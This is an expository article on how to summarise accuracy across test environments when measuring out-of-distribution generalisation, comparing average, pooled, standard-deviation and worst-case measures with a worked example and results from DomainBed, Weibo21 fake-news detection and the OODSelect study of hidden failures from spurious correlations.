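# Average, standard deviation and worst-case accuracy across environments as measures of out-of-distribution generalisation

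## Testing a model in several environments and summarising the results

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data from a different distribution than its training data. Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of their data, training the model on the rest, and counting how many of the set-aside examples it classifies correctly. The test data is then in-distribution (ID), meaning it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The test therefore does not measure OOD generalisation, and a good result gives little assurance that the model will work on data from a new hospital or camera. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the examples of driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that do not generalise from one hospital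 to other health centres.

A better test measures accuracy separately on data from several other sources. People who compare models mostly want one or two numbers, so they commonly summarise the accuracies by their average, standard deviation or lowest value. These statistics can rank the same models differently, so the choice of statistic can decide which model is used.

### Why one shifted test set is not enough

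Much published work uses a single OOD test set per task. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked how far such a result can be trusted. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides how they relate logically, such as whether one entails the other. They fine-tuned language models from two openly available families, OPT and OLMo2, on a small number of examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

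After fine-tuning on 128 examples from the dataset SNLI, the largest OPT model (30 billion parameters) reached 96.1% accuracy on SNLI's own test data, 86.0% on a second dataset, MNLI, and 49.7% on a third, PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. Whether the model looks robust or useless therefore depends on which of the other two datasets it is tested on. The ranking of models also depends on the dataset. The OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model on MNLI, by 86.0% to 84.1%, but lost to it on PAWS, by 49.7% to 69.6%.

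One test set could still stand in for the others if accuracies on all of them rose and fell together. But a model that improves on its training distribution tends to improve everywhere, and that alone produces a correlation. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues recorded accuracies at many points during each fine-tuning run and fitted a curve that predicts each OOD accuracy from the ID accuracy. They then correlated the residuals, the amounts by which the model did better or worse than the curve predicted. For a given pair of test sets, the correlation was positive with some models and negative with others, with no consistent pattern by model size or training dataset.

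The experiment covers one task and models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and it could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test data. Results may well be more regular on other tasks. But the 36-point gap between MNLI and PAWS does not depend on the correlation analysis, and it is reason enough to use more than one test set.

### What counts as an environment

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution; many papers call it a "domain". *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a joint distribution of features and labels. Two environments can therefore differ in the distribution of their features, in how the features relate to the labels, or in both.

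In practice, dataset builders define environments by a recorded attribute. PACS, a widely used image dataset, has 9,991 images in seven classes, and its four environments are styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The four environments in Terra Incognita are camera locations. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists further cases, including Camelyon17, with tissue slides from five hospitals, and iWildCam, with animal photographs from 323 locations. Few datasets have as many environments as iWildCam. Many standard image datasets have four to six, so a statistic computed across them uses only four to six values.

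The division into environments is also a choice. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that dividing the same data differently might show larger and harder shifts than the recorded environment labels do, and that nobody knows how well shifts of the recorded kind imitate those in real use. Any summary across environments has the same limits. For example, if all the hospitals in a test use the same scanner, no summary of their results can show how accurate the model would be with a different one.

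Why should accuracy differ between environments at all? Part of the answer is that some environments are simply harder. Another part lies in how training works. Most models come out of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training: it adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

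Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction for example i, y_i is the correct label, and ℓ measures the error. ERM uses any feature that lowers this average, including one with a spurious correlation to the label, meaning a correlation that helps prediction in the training environments but weakens or reverses elsewhere. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the model learns to treat grass as evidence for "cow" and does badly on pictures of cows at the beach.

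Yu and colleagues take a small example from the literature that shows how a predictor can depend on the environment. A feature X₁ has variance E², where E differs between environments. The target is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance E². A second feature is an effect of Y, given by X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1 in every environment. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has slope 1 in every environment. The best linear prediction from X₂ has slope 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E = 1 and 0.95 when E = 3. A predictor that uses X₂ therefore has the wrong slope when E changes, and a developer with data from only one environment cannot detect this.

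### Two ways to obtain K accuracies

Suppose there are K test environments, and environment k supplies n_k labelled test examples. The per-environment accuracy A_k is the share of them that the model classifies correctly:

$$A_k = \frac{\text{number of correct classifications in environment } k}{n_k}.$$

The simplest procedure is to train one model and test it in K environments that were not used in its training. All K accuracies, and any summary of them, then describe the same model. The language-model results above were obtained this way, with K = 7.

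When there are few environments, keeping some for testing leaves too little to train on. Image classification researchers now mostly use leave-one-environment-out testing instead. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the procedure for PACS, a dataset of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of the styles and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with a new model until each style has been the test environment once. They report the four accuracies and their average.

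Those four accuracies come from four different trained models, so their summary describes the training algorithm rather than any one model. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) makes this distinction in its notation, which compares algorithms and treats a model as what an algorithm produces from a given set of environments. The algorithm includes the procedure for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the public testbed DomainBed around leave-one-environment-out testing. In their experiments, they ran a random search over 20 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

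When one fixed model is tested in every environment, the lowest accuracy shows where that model does worst. Leave-one-environment-out testing trains a separate model for each test environment, so the lowest accuracy shows which environment is hardest to generalise to from the other K − 1. The standard deviation then reflects differences between the trained models as well as between the test environments. If a developer goes on to train another model on all K environments, no unseen environment is left to test it on.

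*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues) calls the leave-one-out strategy a compromise forced by the limited number of environments, and offers a larger dataset to address this. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that the protocol tests each trained model in one environment and allows different hyperparameters for each, whereas a deployed model has to work in all its environments with the same settings. They add that the protocol makes it possible to tune on the test data, accidentally or deliberately.

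To measure how much such tuning can gain, they chose hyperparameters using the test data and compared the results with those from a legitimate choice. On three environments of NICO++ (grass, outdoor and water), using the test data raised average accuracy by 1.26 points with one test environment per model, and by 0.72 points with three. They advise testing every trained model in several environments. That seems right when a dataset has enough environments, but in one like PACS, holding out two styles leaves only two for training.

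### The three statistics

Whichever procedure supplied them, the K accuracies yield an average Ā, a standard deviation s and a minimum:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A_k-\bar{A}\right)^2}$$

$$A_{\min} = \min(A_1, \dots, A_K)$$

The average gives every environment the same weight, whatever its size, while pooled accuracy is calculated over all test examples together. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024), which uses ten OOD test sets, calls the first "macro" and the second "micro". The minimum, or worst-case accuracy, covers only the K tested environments, whereas *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines OOD risk as the worst case over all environments the model could encounter.

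Some authors divide by K − 1 instead of K when calculating the standard deviation. Kuang and colleagues do so in their "stability error", which they compute from error rates. Using error rates makes no difference, because error is one minus accuracy and so has the same standard deviation. Dividing by K − 1 multiplies the result by √(K/(K − 1)), an increase of 12% for five environments and 15% for four. This doesn't change how models tested in the same environments rank by standard deviation, but results from papers that use different divisors can't be compared directly.

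The figure after the ± sign in tables of results usually describes variation across repeated training runs. When Boglioni and colleagues report 86.0 ± 3.9 for the OPT model on MNLI, the 3.9 describes variation across three fine-tuning runs tested in one environment. It does not measure the drop from MNLI to PAWS.

Surveys list the three statistics side by side. In an appendix to *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, on evaluating graph neural networks (models for data such as molecules and social networks), Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023) recommend the average and standard deviation for a broad view of stability, and worst-case accuracy for applications that cannot tolerate extreme failures. They give no advice for cases where the statistics disagree. Researchers often choose a statistic by habit. Most benchmarks report the average over test environments, according to the 2024 survey by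 Yu and colleagues. Benchmarks that concern small subpopulations within the data emphasise results on the worst group, where a group is a labelled subset of the examples.

### A worked example

The following table gives invented accuracies for four models, A to D, each tested in the same five environments. Accuracies are percentages, and the standard deviation is in percentage points.

| | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Env. 5 | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum |
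|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 100 | | | |
| Model A | 92 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 58 | 84.0 | 13.0 | 58 |
| Model B | 84 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 80 |
| Model C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 0 | 70 |
| Model D | 98 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 84.8 | 6.7 | 80 |

Model A's five accuracies add up to 420, so the average is 84.0. The deviations from it are 8, 7, 6, 5 and −26. Their squares add up to 850, of which environment 5 contributes 676. Dividing by five gives a variance of 170, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 13.0.

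The models rank D, A, B, C by average accuracy and C, B, D, A by standard deviation, with the smallest first. B and D tie for first by worst-case accuracy, followed by C and then A. Model A therefore ranks second by average accuracy but last by the other two measures. Model C has a standard deviation of zero, the best possible value, although B and D are both more accurate in every environment.

Models B and D have equal accuracy in environments 2 to 5, but D is 14 points more accurate in environment 1. Switching from B to D would therefore not reduce accuracy in any of the five environments. D's average is 2.8 points higher, and their minimums are the same. However, D's standard deviation is almost five times B's, so a developer who chose the model with the lower standard deviation would choose B.

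The three measures can also disagree on real results. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, each treated as an environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their own ERM results on VLCS with those of the strongest earlier method they had found. ERM scored 97.6%, 63.3%, 72.2% and 76.4%, and the earlier method scored 95.5%, 67.6%, 69.4% and 71.1%. ERM has the higher average, 77.4% against 75.9%, and this is the measure Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use to compare the two. But ERM's lowest accuracy is 4.3 points below the earlier method's, and its standard deviation, calculated from the same four numbers, is 12.6 points against 11.4. Both sets of results come from leave-one-environment-out testing, so they compare training procedures rather than individual models. The comparison is also imperfect because ERM used a larger network than most earlier work on this dataset.

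## Average accuracy and the failures it can hide

Average accuracy gives each of the K environments a weight of 1/K, so a serious failure in one environment may change the average very little. A failure on only some of the examples in one environment may change it even less.

### What the average estimates

Suppose someone picks one of the K test environments at random, each with probability 1/K, and then picks a random example from it. The chance that the model classifies this example correctly is the mean of its true accuracies in the K environments, and Ā estimates that chance. If some environments are more likely than others, the weights have to change. When environment k has probability w_k, the expected accuracy is

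$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

Average accuracy weights every environment equally, with w_k = 1/K. Pooled accuracy weights each environment by its share of all test examples, with w_k = n_k/(n₁ + … + n_K).

In the worked example, environment 1 supplies 4,000 of the 10,000 test examples, so it has 40% of the weight in pooled accuracy and 20% in average accuracy. Environment 5 supplies 100 examples and has weights of 1% and 20%. The results for the four models are:

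| | Average accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| Model B | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Model C | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Model D | 84.8 | 88.6 |

D has the highest average accuracy, but A has the highest pooled accuracy. Compared with A, D is 6 points better in environment 1, 8 points worse in each of environments 2, 3 and 4, and 22 points better in environment 5. The average weights all five environments equally, so D leads by 0.8 points. Pooled accuracy gives environment 5 1% of the weight and environments 2, 3 and 4 a combined 59%, so A leads by 2.1 points.

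Pooled and average accuracy both make an assumption about how much each environment matters. Pooled accuracy is the better estimate if the environments appear in the test set in the same proportions as in use. This is roughly true when a developer draws the test set at random from the model's real workload. But test-set sizes often depend on other factors, such as which hospital had already digitised its slides, and then pooled accuracy mostly describes the places where data was easy to get. Average accuracy avoids this problem, but it gives a clinic with 1% of the patients the same weight as one with 40%. Anyone choosing between A and D therefore needs some idea of how often each environment will occur.

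Another way to justify equal weights is to treat the tested environments as a sample from a larger population. For one of their methods of choosing hyperparameters, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assume that training and test environments come from a "meta-distribution", a probability distribution over environments, and that the aim is the highest expected accuracy under it. Average accuracy then estimates how well a model will do in a new environment from the same population. Equal weights are appropriate because random sampling already picks common kinds of environment more often.

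But dataset builders rarely sample environments at random. They chose the four image styles in PACS, for example, and it's unclear what population these could represent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that most datasets of this kind reflect realistic situations. They point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

Weighting environments equally also increases the sampling error. Model A's accuracy of 58% in environment 5 comes from only 100 examples, so its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 4.9 points, and a fifth of that error enters the average. Over all five environments, A's average accuracy has a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 0.3 points for its pooled accuracy. D's lead in average accuracy is only 0.8 points, so a fresh set of test examples could easily put A first.

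### DomainBed and the one-point finding

Before 2020, papers on image classification reported average accuracy over test environments, but they used different network architectures, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters. DomainBed gave researchers a common procedure and a single score. For each algorithm, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz averaged the accuracies over each dataset's test environments, then averaged the results over seven datasets. Every dataset therefore counts equally, however many environments it has. Each of the four styles in PACS makes up 1/28 of the score, and each of the six rotation angles in Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, makes up 1/42.

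The version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021 covers 14 algorithms and about 58,000 trained models. They report in the abstract that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under the same experimental conditions. CORAL had the highest average accuracy, at 67.5%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. CORAL trains a network so that its internal features have the same mean and covariance in every training environment. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. This was discouraging because many of the 13 other algorithms were designed specifically to generalise to new environments.

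These scores depend on how the researchers chose hyperparameters. For the average accuracies above, they pooled held-out examples from each training environment and kept the settings with the highest accuracy on the pooled set. In a second analysis, they left out one training environment at a time and kept the settings with the highest average accuracy over the left-out environments. ERM then scored 63.2% and CORAL 65.0%. This 1.8-point gap contradicts their statement that the one-point limit holds for every selection method they tried.

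Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also caution that a claim such as "no algorithm beats ERM" can be verified only for a specific experimental setting. They add that many of the algorithms behave like ERM under some hyperparameter settings, for example when a penalty term has a coefficient of zero. This helps explain why so many of the scores were close together.

The finding is now mostly out of date as a claim about the best possible score. Later researchers averaged a network's weights over the course of training, combined the predictions of several such networks, and beat ordinary ERM's average on DomainBed by about four points with the same ResNet-50 architecture. The comparison favours the newer method because it sets several networks against one, and each of those networks is still trained with ERM. The weaker claim that no specialised training algorithm reliably beats ERM has lasted longer.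 *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that support it, covering both DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real applications.

### High scores can offset a low one

The one-point finding is about averages over seven datasets. Differences on single datasets are often much larger. In the 2021 results, CORAL beat ERM by 2.2 points on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects. Another algorithm, ARM, beat ERM by 4.7 points on Colored MNIST and lost by 5.4 points on DomainNet. ARM's overall average was 66.1%, only half a point below ERM's.

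A low average can also come mainly from one bad result. MMD, a method that matches feature distributions between training environments, was within one point of ERM on five of the seven datasets, but it scored 23.4% on DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9%. That gap accounts for about three quarters of MMD's 3.3-point deficit in the overall average. MMD's DomainNet score also varied between repeated runs, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so the method may have failed in some runs and worked in others.

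Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz separately compared ERM with published results on four datasets. ERM averaged 81.9%, while the strongest competitors, chosen separately for each dataset, averaged 81.6%. ERM led by 0.8 points on Rotated MNIST, 1.6 on VLCS and 1.0 on Office-Home, but trailed by 2.3 on PACS. Despite ERM's higher average, a developer whose images resemble those in PACS would have had good reason to choose the competitor.

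The same thing happens between environments of one dataset. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that detect fake news. One of its datasets, Weibo21, contains 9,074 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, each with text and an image. The posts fall into nine topics, which serve as environments, and a system must classify each post as real or fake. The table below gives percentages for three of the systems. EGMD is the system Feng and colleagues propose, and the unweighted averages are calculated from their figures for the nine topics.

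| | Reported accuracy | Unweighted average | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMD | 91.63 | 92.5 | 89.66 (disaster) | 96.43 (science) |
| DAMMFND | 91.58 | 91.7 | 86.96 (military) | 95.41 (entertainment) |
| MMDFND | 88.65 | 88.1 | 75.00 (science) | 97.37 (military) |

EGMD and DAMMFND have almost the same reported accuracy, but their accuracies on their weakest topics differ by 2.7 points. MMDFND's reported accuracy is about three points lower than the other two, yet it is the most accurate of the three on military posts. It misclassifies a quarter of the science posts, and its accuracy differs by 22.4 points between its best and worst topics.

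Feng and colleagues use these results to show that an average can mask failures, but the figure they call average accuracy is pooled accuracy, which weights each topic by its test-set size. With equal weights, EGMD leads DAMMFND by 0.8 points instead of 0.05. EGMD is more accurate in six of the nine topics, but the three where it is less accurate include entertainment, the second-largest. So the unequal test-set sizes, not averaging itself, hid part of the difference between the two systems. For MMDFND, equal weights make little difference, and the unweighted average of 88.1% also hides its result in science.

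Science is also the smallest topic, with 236 posts, including those for training. Society has 2,615, so ERM gives it about 11 times as much weight in training. To examine the effect of topic size, Feng and colleagues built a version of the dataset in which every topic has between 1,282 and 1,627 posts. On this version, MMDFND's accuracy in science was 91.1%, and its range across topics fell to 3.7 points. Its pooled and unweighted accuracies were both 91.6%, as expected when topics are similar in size.

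More training data for science is a likely reason for the improvement, but the test also became easier in one respect. The share of science posts that were real rose from 61% to 80%, so a system that labelled every science post as real would score about 80%.

All nine topics appear in the training data, so the Weibo21 results show uneven accuracy across known environments, not generalisation to new ones. Feng and colleagues also trained systems on an older collection of Weibo posts and tested them on Weibo21, which is closer to an OOD test. EGMD's overall accuracy fell to 79.4%, with 74.8% in its weakest topic, while DAMMFND scored 76.7% overall and 70.9% in its weakest topic. Here the overall figures do separate the two systems, but they still exceed accuracy in the weakest topic by 4.6 points for EGMD and 5.8 points for DAMMFND.

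### Similar environments can outweigh a different one

An average that weights every environment equally gives more weight to the kinds of environment that are more common in the test set. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90% in every hospital with one type of scanner and 58% in every hospital with another. Its average accuracy is 83.6% across four hospitals of the first type and one of the second. With nineteen of the first type and one of the second, the average rises to 88.4%, although the model's accuracy with each scanner is unchanged.

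Rotated MNIST has a mild version of this problem. Its six environments rotate the digits by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out one angle at a time for testing. When the test angle is one of the middle four, the training data contains digits turned both less and more than the test digits. When it is 0° or 75°, the model has to extrapolate. ERM scored 98.8% or 98.9% at each of the middle angles, 95.9% at 0° and 96.4% at 75°. The average of 98.0% means an error rate of 2%, but the error rate is about 4% when the model has to extrapolate. Adding more intermediate angles to the dataset would probably raise the average without making any model better at extrapolation.

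The way a developer divides the data can even reverse a ranking. In the worked example, suppose environment 2 is a hospital with two buildings, and the developer records each building as a separate environment. Both models have the same accuracy in each building as they had in the hospital as a whole. There are now six environments:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{A}} = \frac{92+91+91+90+89+58}{6} = 85.2$$

$$\bar{A}_{\text{D}} = \frac{98+83+83+82+81+80}{6} = 84.5$$

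Model A now has the higher average, although neither model's predictions have changed. Pooled accuracy stays the same because the two buildings together contain the same 3,000 test examples. Average accuracy therefore depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between environments, and pooled accuracy depends on how many examples come from each environment.

A developer can group similar environments, average accuracy within each group, and then average across the groups. In the scanner example this gives 74%, regardless of how many hospitals have each scanner. But the developer has to decide which environments belong together and how likely each group is, so the result still depends on a judgement about future use.

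### Failures inside one environment

The accuracy A_k is itself an average over all the test examples in environment k. If a model does badly on one kind of example and well on the rest, A_k may look satisfactory. No choice of weights for the environments can then reveal the problem.

Such failures matter for a common argument about spurious correlations. Among models trained on the same data, those with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. The relationship is often close to linear after a probit transformation, which applies the inverse of the normal distribution function and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line". Some researchers take it as evidence that spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that relies on one should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy.

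Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the pattern often results from combining different kinds of OOD example. Suppose, for example, that a weak model and a strong model are tested in the same OOD environment. On three quarters of the examples, the weak model scores 76% and the strong model 72%. On the remaining quarter, the weak model scores 52% and the strong model 88%. Overall, the weak model scores 70% and the strong model 76%, so the strong model generalises better on average even though it does worse on most of the examples.

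To look for such examples in real datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect. They train N models on the ID data and test each of them on d OOD examples. They record the results in a table Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if it does not. A subset of S examples is a list of values s_j, each 1 or 0, that add up to S. The accuracy of model i on the subset is

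$$a_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{d} Z_{ij}\, s_j.$$

OODSelect searches for the subset of size S that has the lowest correlation, across the N models, between this accuracy and ID accuracy. Both accuracies go through the probit transformation first. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the researchers let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

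$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\, a(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term penalises selections of the wrong size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This procedure doesn't guarantee the best subset, so a larger or more negative one may exist.

Each dataset had between 710 and 4,200 models, which differed in architecture, initial weights and hyperparameters. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find subsets, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report.

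On the full OOD data, every correlation was strongly positive. In Terra Incognita, with the camera location L46 as the OOD environment, the correlation was 0.89, but it was −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the L46 images. The largest subset relative to its dataset came from a chest X-ray task in which models decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The models trained on four datasets, and the OOD environment was a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 MIMIC-CXR images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. An appendix to the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the strength of the negative correlation is uncertain.

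The figures in the table below all come from the appendix. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset, among the sizes the researchers tried, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last two columns give the correlations for two control subsets of the same size, one chosen at random and one containing the examples the models misclassified most often.

| OOD data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Random control | Most misclassified |
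|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
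| Terra Incognita, L46 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The random controls have almost the same correlations as the full data, so a smaller sample alone does not produce a negative correlation. The other control tests whether OODSelect just picks difficult or mislabelled examples. For small subsets of the chest X-rays, it clearly does not. On 1,000 images, the correlation was −0.93 for OODSelect and zero for the most misclassified images. The difference was smaller on 500 images from hospital 5, where the correlation was −0.87 for OODSelect and −0.51 for the most misclassified images, so difficulty may explain part of the effect there.

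The rank correlations are a further reason for caution. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold with this measure, and it is negative for most of the datasets, but it is positive for PACS and for the 60,000 images from hospital 5. Both measures are clearly negative on a subset of 15,000 images from that hospital, at −0.58 and −0.71. The evidence for PACS is weak at every size, and Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a subset as small as theirs may not be informative.

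### Could the search create the result?

One objection is that OODSelect searches for negative correlations, so it is bound to find some. With thousands of examples to choose from, the search could pick out chance differences between models in the examples they got right.

The main reply is that the reported correlations come from models that were not used in the search. If the subsets reflected only quirks of the models used to find them, the negative correlation should disappear with new models. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried a stricter split, in which the two sets of models shared no architecture family. For instance, if ResNets were used to select the examples, none were used in the final test. The correlations changed in strength, but the researchers reached the same conclusions. They also ran the search separately for each subset size and found that the resulting subsets overlapped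 more than random selections would.

They also reply that such a search can fail, because a large subset with a negative correlation need not exist. PACS partly supports this, since the correlation had already risen to about zero at 750 sketches. But the search reached −0.3 on some subset of every dataset in the table, so the size of the subset is more informative than its existence. A negative correlation on 25,000 online comments is much harder to dismiss than one on 250 sketches, which could have many explanations.

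These replies are incomplete, because the researchers tested the subsets on new models but not on new examples. Other models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images. Whether they would also fail on future images depends on whether the selected images share a feature that will recur. In Terra Incognita they seem to, because the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the images left out include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full data. That difference is real but too small to explain by itself why accuracy falls on three quarters of the images. The researchers also had language and vision models describe what set the selected images apart, but the results were inconsistent.

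Unfamiliar appearance alone doesn't identify the images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images have similar numbers. They used it to select the OOD images farthest from the ID images, and the correlations for these subsets were often positive.

Even a reproducible negative correlation can come from differences in labelling rather than a spurious feature of the images. The chest X-ray datasets differ in their annotation guidelines as well as their scanners and patients. A model that learns the guidelines behind its training labels very well could lose accuracy on borderline images that another hospital's staff label differently. OODSelect would pick out these images too. The failure would still matter to anyone using the model in that hospital, but the remedy would be to agree on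 the labels rather than remove a misleading feature.

The results may also be specific to models trained on the ID data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, and the lowest for each dataset ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as evidence of robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both have been unfamiliar to these models or both in their training data.

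### When is a correlation spurious?

Some researchers would not call a correlation spurious if it helps on OOD data as a whole. On this view, it is reasonable for a model to use daylight as a clue if this improves its overall accuracy at a new camera location, even though it does worse on night-time images there. Salaudeen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a benchmark built from real data can contain the same harmful association, for example between occupation and gender, in its training and test environments. A model that relies on the association then scores well on OOD data but gives worse results for people who do not fit it.

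The two sides can agree on every measured accuracy and still disagree about how to weight each kind of example. If the test data has the same mix of examples as future use, and all errors are equally serious, the model with the higher average will make fewer mistakes. If night-time images are more common in use than in the test, or if errors on some patients are more serious, the average uses the wrong weights. This is the same problem as choosing between average and pooled accuracy, but it is harder to solve because nobody has recorded which examples belong together.

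Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on new OOD benchmarks and reporting accuracy on any large subsets it finds. They have released the subsets for the datasets they studied, so other researchers don't need to repeat the search. Running the method on a new dataset requires hundreds or thousands of trained models, so a developer with only a few cannot use it. Their own experiments took between 106 and 350 hours of GPU time per dataset.

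The lowest accuracy over labelled environments can also hide failures. In Terra Incognita, all the selected images come from location L46, which counts towards the minimum only through its average accuracy over 6,122 images. Two models can have the same accuracy at every location even if one spreads its L46 errors evenly across the images and the other makes nearly all of them at night. Both models then have the same minimum and standard deviation, unless someone labels the night-time images as a separate environment.

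## Standard deviation across environments as a measure of stability

Researchers often treat a low standard deviation s across environments as evidence of stability, because a model that relies on the same dependable features in every environment should do about equally well in all of them. But s can also be low because a model is equally poor in every environment, and a good model can have a high s because some environments are harder than others.

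### Why a small spread suggests stability

A model that relies on a spurious feature should be more accurate where the feature agrees with the label than where it does not. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* gives an example in which the standard deviation can reveal this reliance when the average and the minimum do not. The example uses Colored MNIST, where the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and in some environments colour agrees with the label more often than shape does.

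Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90%, 85% and 80% of the images in three environments. A model that uses only colour has these accuracies, while a model that uses only shape has 75% accuracy in each environment. The colour model has a higher average (85%) and minimum (80%), but its standard deviation is 4.1 points and the shape model's is zero. In a new environment where colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images, the colour model's accuracy would fall to 10% and the shape model's would still be 75%.

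This only works because the link between colour and label varies across the tested environments. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images in all three environments, the colour model would also have a standard deviation of zero.

### Dividing by K or by K − 1

The two versions of the standard deviation have slightly different meanings. With divisor K − 1, the variance s² is half the average squared difference in accuracy between two different environments. With divisor K, the average also includes each environment paired with itself, which adds differences of zero and makes the result smaller. For model A in the worked example, the standard deviation is √(850/5) = 13.0 with divisor K and √(850/4) = 14.6 with divisor K − 1.

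Dividing by K is appropriate for describing the tested environments. If they are a random sample from a larger population, dividing by K − 1 is better for estimating the population's variance. The K accuracies lie closer to their own average than to the population's average, so dividing by K underestimates that variance on average. The environments in datasets like PACS are not a random sample, so the case for K − 1 is weak there. NumPy divides by K by default, while pandas divides by K − 1.

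The choice of divisor matters much less than the uncertainty from having only four or five environments. If accuracies are normally distributed across the population of environments and the developer samples five at random, the usual 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value calculated with the divisor K − 1. For an estimate of 5 points, the interval is about 3 to 14 points.

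### Low spread without good performance

Model C has a standard deviation of zero but an accuracy of only 70%. A model that guesses at random between two classes also has a standard deviation of zero, because its true accuracy is 50% in every environment. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* warns that a measure of invariance alone would probably select such a model.

The standard deviation also increases when a model improves in an environment where it was already better than average, which is why model D has a higher standard deviation than B. A developer could reduce D's standard deviation to B's by making D less accurate in environment 1, but this would have no benefit.

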